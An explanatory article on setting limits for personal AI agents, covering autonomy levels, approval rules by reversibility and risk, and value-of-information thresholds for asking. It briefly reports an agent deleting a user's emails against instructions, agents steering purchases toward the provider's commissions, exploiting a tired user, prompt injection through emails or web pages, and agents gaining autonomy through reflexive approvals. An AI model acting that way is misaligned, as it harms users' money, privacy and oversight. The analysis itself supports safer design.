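# Setting limits on what a personal AI agent may do, and telling personalisation from exploitation

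## Personal agents and the parties behind them

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user through that user's own accounts and data. It sends messages, books appointments, and buys or deletes things. It runs on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next prompt. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), describes how the user of an agent delegates a goal and the agent chooses the actions, often many in a row, with little human involvement. Ortutay (2026) illustrates the difference with email in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. A chatbot helps someone word a reply, whereas an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the person might want to say, and send the answer by itself.

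A few additions turn a language model into a personal agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "tools" to mean software that lets the agent carry out actions and change its surroundings, for example by fetching a web page or clicking a button. Credentials (passwords, access tokens, card details) let those tools work inside the user's accounts. Memory carries what the agent has learned in one session into the next, so the user doesn't have to explain twice who her dentist is. Many recent agents can also start a task without a fresh request, when a timer or an incoming email triggers them.

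Personal agents are one of several kinds of AI agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues use a division from New America's Open Technology Institute, which separates agents in consumer apps from workplace agents, used for tasks such as procurement and contract drafting, and from infrastructure agents, used in systems such as public benefits administration. An employer oversees a workplace agent, but a personal agent is overseen only by its user, who is rarely an expert and is often busy.

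Ruth is one such person. She gives an agent access to her email, calendar, shopping account and payment card, and asks it to "keep my life in order". The request is natural, but it doesn't specify what the agent may or may not do. In an ordinary week, the agent might come across an unpaid gas bill, a dentist's appointment that clashes with a school meeting, a parcel that never arrived, and a gym membership Ruth has not used since March. Somebody has to decide what the agent may do about each one, and whether it should mention them at all.

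### What people can use at the end of 2026

Ruth's arrangement is no longer exotic. Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, for people aged 18 and over. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) counts it among the first mass-market agents from a major technology company. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated on Meta's servers, which holds both the agent and the user's data. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the user chooses which apps to connect and how much access each one gives. For example, she can let Muse only read her email, or let it send email as well. Muse makes suggestions unprompted, keeps working after she closes the app, and checks with her before it sends an email or makes a purchase. It can pay through Link, a wallet built by the payments company Stripe that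 generates single-use card numbers. Users can also connect health information, according to Albergotti's *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (2026).

OpenAI followed three weeks later with "dots", at first for subscribers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer, works through the apps that the user connects, and begins with what ChatGPT already remembers about her. She chooses what it can do on its own and can pause it at any time. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, writes that users in the United States can also approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and that dots will soon have their own email addresses. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that they can now sign in to websites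 through a password manager. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some American subscribers have also been able to exchange text messages with their dot since late October, and the dot texts them first when it has something that may be relevant.

Google's Gemini Spark takes on longer tasks that users would otherwise do themselves. In July, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google had opened it to mid-tier subscribers in the United States and to top-tier subscribers in most other countries, though not in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria. In November, Google made a task mode in Gemini free in six countries. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) notes that American users also get AI phone calls to businesses, in all but five states, and card payments that use tokens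 in place of the real card number.

Amazon's agents focus more on shopping. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys products that Amazon does not stock from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon made the feature part of Alexa for Shopping, which, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, uses a user's full shopping history, preferences and audio data. Other agents, including Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, are open source. OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and spread quickly among programmers in the United States and China, although according to the Stanford account its makers built it without safety or security guardrails.

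The products differ more in price and polish than in the access they require. Genasci Smith and colleagues list login credentials, financial records, health information, communication histories and real-time control of the user's computer. Some providers let the user grant parts of this access separately. Meta does so for email, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* also separates reading from a connected account and acting through it. Ruth's four grants let an agent write to anyone she knows and spend her money, even though they look modest beside the full list.

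### Whose interests are involved

The user is the person the agent acts for. Feng and colleagues define a user more broadly, as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. By their definition, if Ruth's agent asks a shop's agent about delivery times, her agent is also a user during that exchange. Ruth's own case is odd under this definition because she made one request, on the first day, and everything her agent does for the next year traces back to it.

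The provider of a personal agent may be more than one company. The developer trains the underlying model, and the deployer turns it into a service. Meta does both for Muse. Someone who installs OpenClaw on her own machine takes over part of the deployer's work, usually without thinking of it that way.

Outside sellers and services are another party, such as the shop, the gas company, the payment firm and the messaging company that carries a dot's texts. They deal with the agent and often gain from what it decides. Some outsiders are hostile and attempt prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that the agent will follow them. Other people are involved without ever having signed up for anything. Meta advertises in its launch statement that Muse can remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends out party invitations. The friends told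 their host what they could not eat, and that information is now stored on a machine in Meta's cloud.

Much writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as they should, considers only the system and its user. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) reports a wider account, proposed by Gabriel and Keeling in 2025, which analyses alignment through the relationship between each pair of four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. An agent can act well in one of these six relationships and badly in another. For example, if Ruth's agent gets her a refund by falsely telling a shop that her parcel never came, Ruth gains but the shop is cheated. For a personal agent, "society" has to include both sellers and the user's friends, whose interests have little in common.

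Type 4 misalignment, one of the failures on Gabriel and Keeling's list, bears directly on personal agents. In this kind of failure, the system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense. Gabriel and Keeling observe that standard framings of the alignment problem have tended to leave it out. Suppose Ruth needs a kettle, and her agent picks one that costs $12 more than an equally good model because the agent's provider earns a commission on the more expensive one. The agent interpreted the request correctly, stayed within its permission and bought a working kettle, so it would pass a test that looks for errors.

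People usually raise different dangers. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz worries that others could take advantage of the agents or that the agents could go beyond their instructions, but the kettle involves neither. Lange, who argues that developers owe users the duties of a fiduciary (someone bound to act for another's benefit), gives a reason for treating the developer as a party in its own right. The developer chose, maintains and may revise every feature of the agent that the user deals with. An agent could therefore serve Ruth well on Monday and rank shops differently after an update on Tuesday. Lange leaves open how far the argument applies when users run open models on their own machines, because no developer then has the same continuing control.

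It is harder to say how often Type 4 misalignment happens in consumer agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues offer Amazon as their clearest example of the tension. Amazon gains if shoppers stay in its app, if it captures data on what they buy from competitors, and if recommendations favour its advertising partners. As of August 2026, it did not tell users how the agent weighed Amazon's products against alternatives. This establishes a motive and a lack of disclosure, but it is not evidence that the agent steers anyone, and an outsider would have trouble finding out whether it does.

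### Autonomy, capability, agency and initiative

Writers on agents often use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably, and product announcements mix both with ability. Feng and colleagues distinguish them, which helps anyone setting limits on an agent because a different control governs each.

*Capability* is how well the agent can do a task. An agent that goes through forty messages from a school and finds the one that moves the parents' meeting to Thursday is capable at that task.

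*Agency* is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Feng and colleagues grant that software may have no true intentions, and use "intention" to mean any impetus to act. In practice, an agent's tools limit what it can do. If Ruth lets the agent read her calendar but not change it, the agent can find the clash with the dentist appointment but can't fix it.

*Autonomy* is how far the agent's designers have let it operate without the user's involvement. Two versions of the agent can have the same model and tools, including write access to the calendar, but differ in autonomy. One moves the appointment itself, while the other proposes a new time and waits for Ruth.

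An agent shows *initiative* when it starts something that the user's instruction did not call for. For example, Ruth asks when her next dentist's appointment is, and the agent answers, then adds that she is still paying for a gym she does not visit.

Agency and autonomy can vary independently. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that has little agency because its only tool is a calculator, but high autonomy because it runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of sums without supervision. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Initiative is separate from both. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot shows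 plenty of initiative, since nobody asked it to watch the price, but it has little autonomy at the step with consequences, the refund request. An agent that pays the gas bill every month because Ruth told it to shows little initiative but has high autonomy when it makes the payment.

The last of these definitions is hard to apply to Ruth's actual instruction, which was to keep her life in order. Her request plausibly covers paying the gas bill before it is overdue. It might also cover cancelling her gym membership or writing to her sister about a birthday she forgot. The vaguer a standing instruction is, the more an agent can do without seeming to exceed it. This is a reason to decide separately how much initiative the agent may take, instead of inferring it from the request.

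The autonomy an agent exercises can also differ from what its user intended. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox anyway. She had limited its autonomy only in her instructions, and the agent still had a working delete tool. With read-only access, it could not have deleted her emails.

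### Personalisation and exploitation

Personalisation means changing what the agent says or does based on what it knows or infers about the user. For example, if Ruth turns down every train before nine, the agent eventually stops offering them. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person's weakness, dependence or circumstances for someone's gain. Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, but it would clearly be unfair if the agent learned that Ruth agrees to more when she is exhausted and brought her offers from its provider's partners on those evenings. The agent does the same thing technically in both examples, noticing a pattern in how Ruth responds and adjusting to it.

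That overlap is why limits on an agent's actions and tests for exploitation belong to one subject. The access that makes the agent useful also supplies what an exploiter would need. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe an AI travel agent that checks prices against a user's learned preferences and her willingness to pay. Knowing what Ruth will pay lets the agent rule out hotels she cannot afford, but a seller could use the same figure to decide how much to charge her. They also point out that an agent with data from several parts of a person's life can infer things she never disclosed, including cognitive decline, financial distress and immigration status. Ruth's agent can combine the medical appointments in her calendar, a letter from the bank in her email, and her shopping account's record of what she buys at two in the morning, while each company involved had only one of these.

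Giving the agent discretion adds to the problem. Ruth delegated the choice to avoid comparing forty kettles, so she does not see the thirty-nine that the agent passed over. A spending cap offers only limited protection. If she allows up to $50 for household goods, the agent can stay within the cap on every purchase and still always favour the shop that pays its provider. Asking for her approval each time has the same weakness, because she bases her decision on what the agent shows her.

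Ruth could give the agent less data. Kovetz would love an agent's help, but he withholds his email, banking details and health records because he does not trust the agents now on sale with them. However, an agent that cannot read Ruth's email will not find the gas bill. The data that expose her can also be used to protect her, as when a dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. Withdrawing later is harder than declining at the start. Lange observes that users come to rely on a system as they share information and build up a history with it, and as it adjusts to them. After a year Ruth can still switch to another agent, but she would have to teach it everything again. While she uses the first one, she has no access to the training data, evaluations or monitoring she would need to judge whether it is working for her.

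## Sorting actions by how closely the user must be involved

Ruth cannot inspect her agent's training or its provider's monitoring, but she and the provider can decide how closely she is involved in each task. Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They sketch how a developer could build an agent at each level, keeping the model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same. The same exercise can be applied to Ruth's summer holiday.

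### Five roles for the user

At level 1 Ruth is the *operator*. She decides to look at trains before hotels, and the agent helps when she asks, for example by summarising reviews. It may suggest a search, but it does nothing until she agrees. Controlling the whole plan suits high-stakes work and anything she wants to learn to do herself, but it takes up her evening. The agent also has to recognise when a small step involves a question of taste, such as whether a pool is worth an extra hour on the train.

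At level 2 Ruth is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She can see the agent's progress and take over any step. Problems tend to arise when work passes between them. Ruth has to learn what the agent is good at before she can delegate sensibly, and if she changes a date halfway through, the agent has to adjust any work it based on the old one.

A level 3 agent plans and does most of the work, and treats Ruth as a *consultant* who knows things it doesn't, such as that her son gets seasick. She can comment, pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over or edit its work directly. The timing of its questions matters, because if it asks about ferries after building the whole trip around one, it will have to start again when she answers.

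At level 4 Ruth is an *approver*. The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step, and she can specify in advance which steps count as consequential. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They worry that users will approve without attention, that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy, and that an agent may not recognise a consequential step. For example, a non-refundable booking looks much like a refundable one on the screen. Stored passwords also give attackers more targets.

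At level 5 she is an *observer*, who can read the agent's log and press an emergency off switch but has no other way to intervene. If the agent gets the week wrong at the start, it will repeat the mistake in every later booking. Feng and colleagues think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make an exception for closed simulations and for tasks where a person's involvement would make the result worse.

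Such scales are much older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels for agents that companies build in-house, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. Other current scales start from the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels of driving automation and grade an agent by how much it can do without oversight. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set this beside a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, who name their levels after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. (The AI is the consultant at their level 2, whereas the user is the consultant at Feng and colleagues' level 3.)

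The user's role is the most practical starting point for someone writing limits, because it determines features the product must have, such as an editable plan or an approval screen. Performance indicates what an agent could manage alone, but that is not by itself a reason to let it. The five roles omit systems that act unless a person steps in, a useful setting included in the OECD's scale, which Lassiter and Bent also reproduce. For example, Ruth's agent might tell her at noon that at five it will accept the school's invitation, and go ahead if she does not object.

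### Whether autonomy is separate from capability

Feng and colleagues claim that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. They are clearly right about how often an agent stops to check with the user, since Meta could remove Muse's check before purchases without improving the model. Morris and colleagues link autonomy more closely to capability, arguing that advances in capability make higher levels of autonomy possible. The two positions are compatible if capability limits how much autonomy is sensible and the developer chooses within that limit.

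The case for requiring the user's approval is weaker when the user cannot judge what the agent proposes. Suppose the agent reads forty home insurance policies and recommends one that costs $140 less than Ruth's. She can check the price, but she cannot tell whether the cheaper policy excludes some kinds of flooding unless she reads the documents herself, which is the job she delegated. Her approval therefore adds no protection against a mistake about flood cover. Asking for it could even do harm if she rejects the better policy because she has never heard of the insurer.

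Feng and colleagues discuss safety frameworks that measure risk by whether an agent can earn money by itself. They observe that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do this is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none. So the developer controls how often the agent stops for approval, but the amount of checking at each stop also depends on the user. As agents get better at work their users could not do, users will be able to assess fewer of the agents' proposals.

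Moving Ruth down to operator would not help, because she would face the same forty documents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on using AI models to build and defend software, suggests a better remedy: limiting how far an action may be automated based partly on whether it can be checked independently of the model taking it. For insurance, a broker or the insurer's own summary of exclusions could provide that check. The agent could also start the new policy two weeks before the old one ends, so that Ruth has time to find a mistake while she is still covered.

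### The argument against full autonomy

Some researchers would rule out full autonomy, the top of the scale. The best-known case for doing so is in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

1. Agents differ in how much of the program the model controls. In the simplest systems the model only produces text. In more autonomous ones it chooses between branches that the developer wrote, then selects tools and their inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.
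2. Each of these increases transfers control from people to the system.
3. More autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency and assistiveness. For safety, security and privacy, it mainly increases the risks.
4. Below the top level, developers control the code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open routes they did not foresee, and may override human control.
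5. Full autonomy therefore brings many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and nobody should develop it. Semi-autonomous agents may still be worth their risks.

Mitchell and colleagues support the conclusion with a false alarm from 1980. American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The paper's third step is based on a review of research, marketing and news, which they sorted by the values at stake. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so the link between autonomy and risk is a reasoned judgement.

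Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, has an example closer to Ruth's situation. An agent that can buy things from a bank account could also drain it, and at the time companies were holding back from agents that made purchases autonomously. Muse and dots can now pay, but they check with the user, so they are still semi-autonomous.

Defenders of full autonomy reply that it could teach us about human intelligence or compensate for human error. Some add that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would accept full autonomy only if the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities significantly limited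 and its alignment robust. This exception is of little use for a personal agent, because Ruth wants hers to affect things outside itself.

Another objection to involving people is that they slow everything down. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) responds that removing people makes them redundant and leaves them feeling less valued. That may be true when people lose their careers, but few would feel it when an agent handles their gas bill. A better answer for personal agents is that Ruth slows the agent only where it stops for her, and sorting actions well keeps those stops few.

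The most serious difficulty is that the researchers define "fully autonomous" differently. For Mitchell and colleagues, the agent runs its own code beyond predefined constraints; for Adewumi and colleagues, it develops its own objectives; and for Feng and colleagues, the user has no means of involvement. The agent in Feng and colleagues' example can execute code at all five levels, even when the user is the operator. Feng and colleagues count two existing research systems as level 5, while Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Code that runs on an isolated machine without passwords threatens Ruth less than an ordinary payment tool with no spending cap. The narrower demand that someone must be able to stop the agent, and that the agent must not be able to take that power away, holds under every definition.

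### From levels for agents to roles for actions

A single level of user involvement would suit very few of the things Ruth's agent does. If she must approve everything, she will have to confirm every calendar entry, but if she only observes, the agent can cancel her insurance without her approval. An agent that reads her bank statements all night without asking can also do less damage to her finances than one that fills in a transfer and waits for a single click. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by contrasting agents with driving automation. A car only carries passengers from one place to another, whereas agents do so many kinds of things that their autonomy has to be specified together with the permitted actions, the setting and the controls.

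It is better to sort individual actions, looking first at whether anyone can reverse them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Ruth's dentist appointment meets only the first. The agent knows the old time, but the practice may have given the slot to another patient.

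A refund or a replacement is compensation, which leaves things somewhat different from how they were. Even restoring the earlier state can do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased work that someone else had added since. Restoring yesterday's calendar would likewise erase whatever Ruth's family added this morning.

Reversibility is not enough by itself, because a payment that the bank returns in three weeks can still leave Ruth short of rent. *AURA-Eval* (2026) also rates the severity and scale of the harm, the vulnerability of whoever bears it and the sensitivity of the data. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) adds whether an action reaches another party or gives someone standing access. Legal commitment deserves its own place for a consumer, since one click can bind her for a year. Together these give a procedure:

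1. Break the task into actions and describe what each one changes. "Sort out the insurance" contains reading, comparing, buying and cancelling. If the agent cannot tell what an action will do, treat it as irreversible.
2. Refuse anything on the list of banned actions, such as giving a stranger lasting access to an account.
3. Apply the three conditions for restoration. If the action fails one, work out what putting things right would cost and who would have to agree.
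4. Estimate the largest plausible loss in money, time or safety, and compare it with what this user can afford.
5. Identify everyone else the action reaches, and whether any of them is easily harmed.
6. Check what information leaves the user's accounts, and who receives it.
7. Check whether the action makes, changes or ends a contract, or states something as fact in the user's name.
8. Let the most serious answer decide. If every answer is mild, the agent acts and the user observes. If any is serious, she approves. If a mistake would be both permanent and more than she could bear, the agent prepares the action and she carries it out herself.

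A standing permission can reduce how closely the user must be involved when the recipient is known and the loss is capped. Questions of taste need separate treatment because even a harmless choice may depend on something only the user knows. The table applies the procedure to Ruth. Here, "observer" describes her role in a single action, which she can still correct afterwards.

| Action | Can the agent reverse it? | Largest plausible loss | Other people | Data sent out | Legal effect | Ruth's role |
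|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to the school | Yes | None | None | None | None | Observer |
| Add the parents' meeting to her own calendar | Yes | A missed meeting | None | None | None | Observer |
| Pay the usual gas bill | Only with the supplier's help | One bill | None | Payment details | Settles an existing debt | Observer up to a set amount, approver above it |
| Send the reply to the school | No | Embarrassment | School staff | Family plans | Usually none | Approver |
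| Move the dentist's appointment | Only if the old slot is free | A fee and a long wait | The practice | Health appointment | Possible fee | Consultant on times, then approver |
| Buy a $40 kettle | Only by returning it | $40 | The seller | Address, card token | Contract of sale | Approver, unless an allowance covers it |
| Request a refund for the missing parcel | Partly, by withdrawing the claim | A dispute with the shop | The shop | Order details | States a fact in her name | Approver |
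| Forward a medical letter to a new clinic | No | Lasting loss of privacy | Anyone the letter names | Health record | Possible consent to share | Approver, who sees the letter and the address |
| Cancel the gym membership | Only by rejoining | A joining fee or an old, lower rate | None | Membership details | Ends a contract | Approver |
| Cancel the home insurance | Not for days without cover | The cost of a fire or flood | Her household, any mortgage lender | Policy details | Ends cover, may breach a mortgage | Operator; the agent prepares |

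The actions in seven of the ten rows need Ruth's involvement unless she has given a standing permission. They may still make up a small share of the agent's work, since an agent drafts replies every day but cancels insurance perhaps once in several years. Asking too often is still a danger. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking banned actions first, allowing low-risk ones automatically and asking a person only about the rest, because users who see too many prompts click through them.

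Careful people will fill in such a table differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools that agents can use. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement was over whether to count outside observers and who could carry out the repair. Tools' own labels are not a safe substitute. Among 481 tools with comparable labels, the tool's label and the draft rating disagreed on whether to require approval for 61.

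How closely the user must be involved in an action can also depend on what the agent did before it. Opening a web page is normally harmless reading, but once the agent has read Ruth's bank letter, the address it opens can carry her details to whoever owns the site. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded runs to test a rule that requires approval for any action that could send data out after the agent has read some, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify that action, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have stopped it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. All the recordings came from one older model, and nobody reran the agents with the rule in place, so the result shows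 which actions the rule would have caught, not how much harm it would prevent.

### Certificates and assisted evaluation

Ruth can write a table like this, but she can't verify that the agent will follow it. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer submits a working agent with an "autonomy case", arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, runs its own private tests and issues the certificate if the agent passes. The developer must renew the certificate when the agent or its surroundings change.

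The renewal rule is awkward for personal agents, because Ruth changes hers whenever she connects an app. The profiles that Hsu and colleagues have drafted for banks also lapse after material changes, but they include a possible solution. Where many agents run on one platform, the platform gets its own profile, with a ceiling that software prevents any agent from exceeding. A provider could similarly certify that no user's agent can spend money without either a confirmation or a capped permission, whatever apps the user connects. A single counterexample would disprove that claim. Hsu and colleagues would also reject a claimed level if the logs show people approving by reflex, so the test would also depend on how users actually behave.

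Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through *assisted evaluation*. The agent attempts a set of tasks with a user, either a person or another AI, on standby. The tester fixes a pass mark, *T*. In the first round the user gives no help, and an agent that reaches *T* counts as level 5. If it falls short, it tries again with the user involvement typical of level 4, such as approving or rejecting steps. Each further round adds more involvement until the agent reaches *T*, so the result is the least user involvement at which it passes. Because a level 1 result takes five rounds, the tester may start from a guessed level and adjust.

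Unlike an ordinary benchmark, this gives Ruth an idea of how much of her attention a task will need. But it doesn't distinguish caution from clumsiness. An agent designed to stop for approval will fail the unassisted round, as will one that gets stuck, and both may end up at level 4. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. An agent could also reach the 90% pass mark even if one of its failures was disastrous, whereas Hsu and colleagues would withhold a profile from any agent that fails a minimum safety requirement, however good its average. The user on standby during testing is probably more attentive than Ruth is on a weekday evening.

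The larger problem is that a certificate is meant to set an upper limit on what the agent will do without its user, while assisted evaluation measures how little help the agent needs to succeed. An agent that buys Ruth a suitable new policy and then cancels her old one without asking would pass with no help. To test the limit, an evaluator needs tasks in which the right move is to stop. The evaluator could start with the rows of Ruth's table, giving the agent a working tool for each action and nobody to answer its questions, and count how often it goes ahead when it should have waited, as the OpenClaw agent did when it deleted its user's emails.

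## Working out when to act, ask or stay silent

Ruth's table sets out what her agent may do without her, but not whether or when it should bring something up. Even a harmless suggestion takes some of her attention if it arrives during dinner. The agent has to guess what she wants, then weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the bother of interrupting her.

### Two thresholds

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated the choice between acting, asking and staying silent as a problem in decision theory. His example was LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want an appointment. It could then fill one in, ask if she wanted it, or do nothing.

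Horvitz compares these options by expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, then:

value of acting = *p* × (value if she wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value if she does not)

The same sum gives the value of asking and of doing nothing, and each option's value is a straight line when plotted against *p*. Acting is usually the best option if she wants the service and the worst if she doesn't. Asking falls between acting and doing nothing in both cases, because it takes a little of her time but avoids a mistake. This typically produces two thresholds for *p*, and the agent does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

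The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window is more disruptive, so LookOut should be more certain before opening one. If she is in a hurry, a missed chance to help matters more, so the threshold for acting falls. LookOut's users could either assign values to the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also studied when to make the offer. He timed several people and found that the longer a message was, the longer they took to open the calendar after starting to read it, up to a point. LookOut delayed its offers to match. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week, on the principle that it is better to do less and get it right than to guess.

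### Silence, asking, assisting and acting

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to agents based on language models. At each moment the agent chooses whether to stay silent, ask a question, assist (offer a suggestion or draft that the user can reject) or act. It chooses the content and channel at the same time, because both affect whether the intervention is worthwhile. For example, a good suggestion may justify a text message when a vague one would not.

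An agent that stays silent can keep watching and step in later, so Tang and colleagues count the value of those later opportunities as part of the value of silence. The agent should intervene only if its best permitted option is worth more than waiting. An agent that predicts only whether Ruth needs help now would often speak too soon.

To find where one option overtakes another, they write the value of each as *u* + *dp*. Here *u* is its value if the user does not want the service, and *d* is how much more it is worth if she does. Options 1 and 2 are equally good when:

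*p* = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) / (*d*₂ − *d*₁)

Suppose Ruth's sister has invited her for a weekend, and the agent finds a cheap train ticket. Let *p* be the chance that Ruth wants it booked, and assume for now that she has allowed the agent to book. Staying silent is worth 0, and the other values are measured against it. Asking is worth 8 if she wants the ticket and −1 if she doesn't. Booking is worth 10 if she wants it, but −40 if she doesn't, because the ticket is non-refundable.

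The value of asking is −1 + 9*p*, which exceeds 0 when *p* is above 1/9, or about 0.11. The value of booking is −40 + 50*p*, which exceeds the value of asking when *p* is above 39/41, or about 0.95. The agent should therefore ask over most of the range and book only when it is nearly certain. The table shows what happens if the ticket is refundable or the questions are more annoying.

| Ticket and questions | Asking: wanted / unwanted | Booking: wanted / unwanted | Best option as *p* rises |
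|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable, ordinary questions | 8 / −1 | 10 / −40 | Silence, then asking from 0.11, then booking from 0.95 |
| Refundable, ordinary questions | 8 / −1 | 10 / −4 | Silence, then asking from 0.11, then booking from 0.60 |
| Non-refundable, annoying questions | 5 / −4 | 10 / −40 | Silence, then asking from 0.44, then booking from 0.88 |
| Refundable, annoying questions | 5 / −4 | 10 / −4 | Silence, then booking from 0.29; asking is never best |

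These figures leave out the value of waiting. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so that asking about the non-refundable ticket is worth 3.5. Ruth's sister has promised to email this evening to confirm the date, which will settle whether Ruth wants to travel. If the fare is likely to rise by the equivalent of 2 points before then, waiting gives the agent an even chance of a booking worth 8, which averages 4, so it should wait. If it expects the fare to rise by more than 3 points, it should ask now.

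### What a question is worth

A question is useful if the answer could change what the agent does. To calculate the question's value of information, the agent compares the best result it can expect after hearing the answer with the best it can expect now. It then subtracts the burden that the question puts on the user.

For the non-refundable ticket with *p* at 0.9, booking without asking is worth 5 on average. If the agent knew what Ruth wanted, it would book only when she wanted the ticket, which is worth 9 on average, so the information is worth 4. Asking loses her 2 points if she wants the ticket and 1 if she does not, an average of 1.9, so it is worthwhile. For a refundable ticket, the information is worth only 0.4 because a mistaken booking does little harm, so the agent should book without asking.

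Asking a question has no informational value if no answer could change the agent's beliefs, its permission or its choice. For example, asking whether Ruth prefers the aisle or the window gives the agent no useful information when only one seat is left. Tang and colleagues allow that such a question may still have a social purpose, such as politeness.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, simulates answers to several questions and estimates how each answer would change its decision. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds a set penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. They tested this on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence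 passes a fixed threshold, which someone has to tune for each task. The new method needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. However, the researchers had specified how much success was worth in each task, with a correct diagnosis counting ten times as much as a correct animal, and nobody has supplied such figures for Ruth's life.

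Sometimes it is easier to let the agent act and correct it afterwards. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) allows for the user's possible correction when it estimates the value of acting. When simulated users could correct an answer with little effort, the agent often found no advantage in asking first. In a separate test on household tasks, where it could not rely on corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

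Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. They asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so a provider cannot assume an agent will consult its user more if it thinks for longer. Corrections are less useful once a personal agent has done something irreversible, such as sending Ruth's reply to the school.

### Why permission must be a hard constraint

In the table, the threshold for buying the non-refundable ticket falls from 0.95 to 0.88 when Ruth finds questions more annoying, even though she has not given the agent any more freedom and the ticket is no safer. At *p* = 0.9, the agent would now spend her money without asking, despite a one in ten chance that she doesn't want the ticket.

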